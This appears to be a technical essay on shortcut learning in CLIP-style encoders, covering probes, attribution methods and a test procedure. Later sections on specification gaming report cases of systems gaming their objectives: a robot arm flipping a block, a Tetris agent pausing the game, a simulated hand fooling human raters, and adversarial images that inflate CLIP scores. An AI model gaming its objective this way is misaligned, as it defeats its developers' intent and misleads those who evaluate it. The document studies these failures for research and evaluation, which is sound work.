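A linear probe would show that the museum's encoders are degenerate, because a classifier trained on their random vectors cannot recognise a landscape in a new painting. The tester needs labels for each feature that users will want, such as the subject, the colours and the number of people. An untrained network of the same design is a useful baseline because it shows how well a probe could read each feature before training.

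A probe can also test whether the embeddings contain a suspected cue, but finding the cue doesn't show that it affects similarity scores. In Stojnić and colleagues' camera experiment, the cue's effect on those scores did not clearly increase with how well the probe detected it.

A linear probe can miss a feature that the embedding contains in a nonlinear form, as in Tschannen and colleagues' invertible networks. Probes fitted separately to images and captions also don't show whether the two encoders represent a feature along the same direction. A mismatch between these directions was CLIP's main problem with attribute binding in simple scenes.

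The probe can even rely on a shortcut of its own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why. Fitting a probe usually favours small weights, and a feature with high variance needs only a small weight to have a large effect. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the size of that direction's effect on the output, the penalty is

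$$\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A cue with 25 times the variance of the real feature can have the same effect at a 25th of the penalty.

They simulated 1,000 examples in which a cue five times as large as the real feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. An ordinary probe relied on the cue and used noise to fit the exceptions. Whitening the data first, which removes correlations between directions and gives them all equal variance, made accuracy nearly perfect even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples. When the number of noise dimensions is close to the number of examples, whitening can greatly magnify noise, so they recommend a corrected estimate of the covariance.

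### Removing a cue or making it conflict

The most direct way to test a suspected cue is to remove it and see what changes. Any edit may disturb the model, so the test needs a control. Lin and colleagues erased other parts of the picture, and Bleeker and colleagues added markers to only the image or only the caption.

A tester can also keep the cue and vary whether it agrees with the right answer. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when the background fits the object and 60% when it doesn't. If 95% of test pictures have a fitting background, overall accuracy is 93%, and the weakness is barely visible. The tester therefore has to report the two cases separately and include enough pictures with conflicting backgrounds. UrbanCars and the distraction score from Stojnić et al. both work this way. Tests with altered captions also need a text-only baseline, since a model can recognise some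 false captions without the picture.

Both kinds of test cover only the cues on the tester's list. A model that passes a background test may still depend on logos.

### Tracing a similarity score to its parts

Attribution methods divide a similarity score among parts of the inputs, which can reveal unsuspected cues. The usual heat map assigns one number to each part of the image, so for the caption "a dog outside a bakery", it might highlight a shop sign without showing whether the sign matched "dog" or "bakery".

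Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, instead assign a number to each combination of an image patch and a word or word fragment. Let $s(a,b)$ be the similarity of image $a$ and caption $b$, and let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be a black image and a caption of padding tokens. They start from

$$s(a,b)-s(r_a,b)-s(a,r_b)+s(r_a,r_b)$$

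and rewrite it as an integral along straight paths from the empty inputs to the real ones. Since neither encoder depends on the other's input, the integral separates into an image part and a text part. The contribution of image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

where $J^a_{ki}$ is the average effect of image feature $i$ on entry $k$ of the embedding along the path, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for text. Adding up the features within each patch and each token gives the final numbers.

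These contributions sum to the four-term expression, which equals the similarity score only if the empty inputs have similarities near zero. If the score were 0.30 and the other three terms were 0.15 each, the contributions would account for only 0.15 of the score. Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP matches objects in the picture with the corresponding words, but that how well it does so varies greatly between kinds of object. Its errors included confusing objects with their usual surroundings.

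*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) presents another attribution method, which uses game theory to score single tokens and pairs of tokens. Not all attribution methods work on every model. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reports that MaskCLIP, developed on a small CLIP model, gave uninterpretable results for an encoder with 2 billion parameters. Even an accurate attribution map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a dog, the model may be using the dog's shape, its colour or compression patterns in those pixels.

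### "Clever Hans" effects in trained models

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for models that are right for the wrong reasons, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. Their attribution method, BiLRP, finds which pairs of patches contribute to the similarity between two images' embeddings. It traces each entry of the two embeddings back through the network to the pixels, then multiplies the results.

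They first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and captions, using chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. BiLRP attributed the similarity of two such scans to text-like annotations that appeared on both. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's embeddings reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on infected and uninfected patients. It was right on every scan from a large hospital collection, which contained only uninfected patients. On scans from a smaller, more varied collection, balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients.

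The 40% comes from 25 scans, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. The embeddings may not be the only cause of the error. All the COVID-19 scans came from the smaller collection, and about 94% of the uninfected training scans came from the larger one, so any classifier could do well by recognising the source. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test another encoder on this task, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from PubMedCLIP.

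The other cases have better comparisons. For two garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity relied on a printed logo in the corner of both pictures, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three models responded to people in the picture instead of the fish, and CLIP responded to faces in particular. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each model's embeddings and tested them on images in which the cue no longer helped:

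| Test images | CLIP | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of truck, original | 85.0% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Same, with a logo on every image | 80.5% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Sixteen kinds of fish, original | 86.5% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Only images with people, classes balanced | 83.8% | 78.6% | 75.6% | 84.2% |

The logo result fits the attribution well, since only CLIP lost more than a point. The fish result is less clear for CLIP. Its accuracy fell by 2.7 points, but the supervised network's fell by 2.0, so pictures with people may simply be harder. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, which is much stronger evidence.

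Removing the features in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and hardly changed accuracy on the original pictures. This confirms that CLIP's text features caused the errors, but someone searching for street signs would want to keep those features.

### Cues that nobody suspects

BiLRP does not need a suspected cue or information about where an image came from, but a person still has to look at the explanations and notice something odd. A logo in the corner is easy to notice, but a person could miss a difference in sharpness spread over the whole picture.

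Harmless changes to the test pictures, such as different resizing, compression or sources, can help detect cues of that sort. They can reveal that something is wrong before anyone knows what the cue is. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good products. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had depended on fine pixel noise that the better method smooths away.

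Some methods try to reduce dependence on a cue without identifying or labelling it. Whitening is one, and Holstege and colleagues cite two others from 2025, by Bayat and colleagues and by Le and colleagues. These methods rely on assumptions about how cues behave. Whitening, for example, helps when the cue has a higher variance than the real feature, but it cannot restore content that the encoder discarded.

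### A test procedure for a new model

1. Set aside test pairs from sources that contributed nothing to training, such as other websites, cameras and caption writers. Compare the results with those on ordinary held-out pairs.
2. Embed about 25,000 images and their captions. Plot a separate spectrum for each, and compute the effective rank, the average similarity of partners and the distance between the two centres. Compare these with earlier runs of the same method.
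3. Run the tasks the model is for. If it will search mixed collections or supply patch tokens to a language model, test those uses directly.
4. Fit linear probes for the features that users need, with an untrained network as the baseline. Repeat them with whitened embeddings and on the new sources.
5. Apply an attribution method to a random sample of pairs, to the pairs with the highest similarity and to the worst errors. List every cue that appears, and add known ones such as printed text, backgrounds and camera traces.
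6. For each cue on the list, remove it and compare with a control edit. Then test pictures in which the cue conflicts with the right answer, and report the accuracy of the worst group.
7. Test word order with altered captions that a text-only model cannot pick out.
8. Resize and recompress the test images in different ways. If accuracy drops without an obvious reason, go back to step 5 with the images that changed.

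## What do these failures teach about specification gaming?

The museum's encoders match every photograph to its caption by reading the accession number, and the loss requires only correct matches. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised that face. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this failure to the specification, since the learning algorithm worked correctly.

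Goodhart's law is an older and looser idea. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe it as the observation that optimising a proxy measure tends to have perverse results. They also give a formal definition for reinforcement learning. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward that an agent collects under a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), and $J_2(\pi)$ the average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies satisfies

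$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy has to prefer the worse policy. Merely failing to tell the two apart doesn't count.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the designer rewards it for the attic and the bedroom only, a higher reward never means fewer clean rooms. If the designer rewards it for the attic alone, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if together they matter no more than any single room that remains. Captions often fail this condition, because the details they omit may together matter more to a user than any one they mention.

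Shortcut learning can occur in systems that are not agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars always appeared in one pair of corners and moons in the other, and the network learned to classify by location instead of shape. They treat reward hacking as the same problem in agents, and mention an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing.

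### How well the definitions fit contrastive learning

Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming fits these failures if "behaviour" includes whatever a trained network computes. They count the training environment as part of the specification, which in contrastive learning would include the pairs, the distortions and the make-up of each batch. SimCLR's use of batch statistics to match images on the same processor resembles another of their examples, a simulated robot that exploited a flaw in the physics to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together. They also discuss reward tampering, in which an agent changes the reward signal or the preferences behind it. This has no counterpart in contrastive learning, because an encoder takes no actions and cannot rewrite its captions.

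Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking can be applied here by treating encoders as the policies, low loss as the proxy reward, and accuracy on a later task as the true reward. The clock-hand encoders that record only hue or only direction have the same loss, so choosing the wrong one is not hacking. But adding a little noise to the direction encoder raises its loss while leaving the direction readable. The hue encoder then has the lower loss but is useless for reading the direction, so loss and accuracy rank the two encoders in strictly opposite orders, which meets the definition.

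The definition of hackability excludes very little because reversals are so easy to construct. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy identically. Any finite set of policies allows less trivial exceptions. A developer chooses from a finite set of trained models, so it matters more whether reversals occur among those. Reversals do occur there, even without a shortcut. When Char and colleagues enlarged the text encoder, the training loss fell and so did the average zero-shot score.

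*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead measures hacking against a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward. It is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}})<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It suits contrastive learning well because the encoder before training is a natural baseline. CLIP became worse at retrieval after fine-tuning on planted numbers, and a SimCLR encoder was worse at recognising objects on STL-digits after training than before. The definition applies only approximately, because these trained encoders were probably not exact optima.

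Geirhos and colleagues' definition needs only a decision rule, so it is the closest match for the museum and for cows in fields. It misses some of the other failures. For example, an encoder that records only hue can keep matching new clock hands by hue in any collection where hues vary. The encoder fails when someone wants to know the hands' direction, which changes the task but may leave the data exactly the same.

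### Gaming or underspecification?

The best argument for the word "gaming" is that researchers already use such terms for processes that have no intentions. Skalse and colleagues' examples of unintended outcomes include an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. Evolutionary search has no more intention than gradient descent. The word also draws attention to the objective, which is often at fault.

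But the word "gaming" can mislead, because it suggests that the encoder represented the designers' purpose and evaded it. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They propose a version of Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, for machine learning, under which researchers shouldn't credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result. The museum example can be explained without assuming that the encoder represented the designers' purpose.

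The more serious objection is that "gaming" implies that the bad solution scores better on the objective than a good one, when often the two score equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data but may behave very differently in use. The paper contrasts this with structural failures, in which the best model for the training data has to use the misleading cue. Its example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks.

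This difference affects whether a remedy raises the loss. A developer can require the right features without raising the loss if they satisfy the objective as well as the cue does, but removing a cue that helps with prediction raises it. The clock hands are a case of underspecification. Camera traces are structural to the extent that signs of a long lens help the encoder predict the caption in ways that the players and the pitch cannot. A planted number is close to underspecification because, once it separates the pairs, also recording the painting barely changes the loss.

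D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by training the same model several times from different random seeds. If ordinary accuracy stays the same but stress test results vary, the training data did not determine which solution the model learned. Agreement between seeds, however, does not rule out underspecification. Every network in Shah and colleagues' experiment used the digit, although the vehicle would have predicted the label equally well. Gradient descent can favor the same one of two equally predictive features every time, and the result would then look like a structural failure.

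"Underspecification" is the more accurate word for most suppressed features, while "specification gaming" suits cases where the objective scores a worse encoder above a better one. In reinforcement learning, Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Contrastive shortcuts, however, are mostly easy solutions, such as relying on colour or a printed number, and more data can favour a better rule if the shortcut sometimes fails. The warning applies more directly when a trained model's similarity score is used as a target for further optimisation.

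### Raising a CLIP score without improving the match

Developers use CLIP's similarity score to judge how well images match captions, for example when filtering web data. An optimiser can raise this score by changing the image itself. It computes how each pixel affects the score for a caption, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. CLIP's training compared real images with real captions, so it didn't directly constrain the scores of arbitrary pixel patterns. A well-matched photograph and caption typically score only about 0.3 out of a maximum of 1, which leaves plenty of room for the optimiser to increase the score.

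The geometry allows one picture to score highly for many captions at once. If ten captions each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the others, a unit vector along their average has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+9\times0.5)/10}=0.74$ with each of them. Even if the ten captions were all at right angles, the similarity would be $\sqrt{1/10}=0.32$, about what a real photograph gets for its own caption. The calculation shows that such a point exists on the sphere, but not that any image maps to it.

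Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for such images. They maximised the lowest score over a set of captions, so that no caption was left behind, and tried three kinds of search:

- Free pixel search starts from random pixels and follows the gradient for 1,000 steps.
- Evolutionary search needs only the scores, not the model's weights. It varies the input to an image decoder taken from Stable Diffusion.
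- Limited pixel search starts from an existing picture and changes each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Ten famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against captions giving their titles and artists. The image from free pixel search scored 0.54 or 0.55 against all ten captions, and the altered picture scored between 0.45 and 0.49. The evolutionary search, which could produce only what the decoder could draw, reached 0.32 to 0.38. Restricting the search lowered the scores but did not prevent objective gaming.

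Freiberger and colleagues then targeted 25 ImageNet classes with a single fooling image and measured the share of real validation photographs from those classes that scored lower than it. They also tested a defence that moves CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the gap between their centres.

| Search method | Ordinary CLIP | Same image, embeddings shifted | New image made for the shifted model |
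|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixel search | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| Limited pixel search | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

On average, the images also outscored 74% to 89% of real photographs in the 975 classes that the search had not targeted. BLIP and SigLIP were vulnerable too.

Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the weakness is closely related to the modality gap. The defence stops the old images, but images found by a new search against the shifted model still outscore a large share of real photographs. Since the shift leaves about half the gap in place, the experiment can't show whether the remaining weakness comes from the gap or from something else.

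A deliberate attack shows that high-scoring nonsense exists, but gives little evidence of how soon ordinary optimisation would reach it. Skalse and colleagues write that in reinforcement learning, proxy and true reward typically rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses. Freiberger and colleagues did not trace this pattern. An image generator trained to raise its CLIP score might improve for a long time before its pictures stopped matching their captions.

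*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) provides some evidence from a less hostile setting. One method it compared used a network to propose edits to training pictures and CLIP to check that each edit had kept the object. The network painted over the object, and CLIP still accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

### Is a lower loss evidence of the intended solution?

Robinson and colleagues found that lower loss can accompany worse object recognition, and they present this as a qualification of Wang and Isola's work on alignment and uniformity. Both results can hold, because the loss can be a fair guide to performance among models that use similar features but is a poor guide to which features a model uses.

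This lesson applies well beyond representation learning. D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests. Their evidence extends the lesson to held-out accuracy, which many developers trust more than training loss.

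### Does a remedy block only the failures it describes?

Several remedies for failures in contrastive training still allow a related failure. VICReg's penalties permit the X-shaped cloud, and training on swapped captions can teach a text encoder to spot altered sentences. Freiberger and colleagues trained a detector that recognised fooling images with 99% accuracy, but its test images came from the same limited pixel search as its training images.

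Alavi tested the claim directly on photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, such as a corner patch and a colour tint. Training randomised the first four cues, which made them useless. Accuracy then fell by 42 points on pictures in which only the other four cues pointed to the wrong animal. It fell significantly for 11 of the 15 combinations of those four cues and improved for none.

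A remedy is also a specification, so it can be wrong too. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds, with a watermark as a second cue, and randomised the background during training. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with a bird of the other class but kept the old label, that accuracy fell to 63.4%, lower than with no remedy.

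Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better reward for the Lego task would also require the red block to be upright and lined up with the blue one, and that designers easily miss conditions like these. Learning the reward from human feedback removes the need to list every condition, but the reward can still be gamed. In one case, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, which led people to judge that it had grasped the object.

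### Does removing one cue strengthen another?

Alavi credits Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) with documenting the "Whac-A-Mole" effect on UrbanCars: methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. For example, Alavi found that Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on its earlier mistakes, closed the accuracy gap due to backgrounds but widened the gap due to companion objects to 16.4 points.

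Alavi's explanation uses a linear classifier that adds up a contribution from each feature. Suppose the object has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. If only the background is misleading, the total is $3-4+2=1$, and the classifier is right. Randomising the watermark in training removes its contribution, and the total becomes $3-4=-1$. The classifier then gets these pictures wrong because the watermark no longer helps offset the background, even though the background has no more weight than before.

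Removing the watermark still improves the worst case, where both cues mislead, by raising the total from $-3$ to $-1$. Randomising the background instead leaves only the watermark's 2 against the object's 3, so removing that one cue is enough to get every combination right. In this model, removing a cue never harms the worst group, but it can harm others.

The results on bird photographs matched the model's predictions. When only the watermark was misleading, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. When only the background was misleading, randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. For a CLIP image encoder, the average changes were also in the predicted directions. These were classifiers trained with labels, so the results do not establish the effect for contrastive training. Alavi also discloses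 that AI tools drafted the proofs and helped to run the experiments, which makes independent replication more important than usual.

Camera traces gave the opposite result. Stojnić and colleagues found that their JPEG-trained layer also reduced distraction from other traces, which they say contradicts Li, Evtimov and colleagues. In the same study, strengthening the link between JPEG settings and classes also made resizing, camera make and aperture easier to predict from a network's features, so the traces appear to share a low-level signal. They share it only partly, since adding blur to training noticeably reduced sensitivity to image processing but hardly affected sensitivity to cameras.

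The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. Alavi's model gives each cue a separate input, so removing one cannot weaken another, but the traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied overlap. Stojnić and colleagues also measured distraction one trace at a time, whereas Alavi's losses appear only when one cue misleads and another helps. A test that combined different JPEG settings with different backgrounds could show whether hiding the JPEG settings also reduces accuracy on some pictures.

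Beyond representation learning, the outcome depends on how the cues are related. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model inferred gender from the names of women's colleges, which carried the same information and could replace the first cue. Whatever the relation, the worst-group score alone can hide losses in other groups. In both of Alavi's bird experiments, that score rose while other groups lost accuracy.
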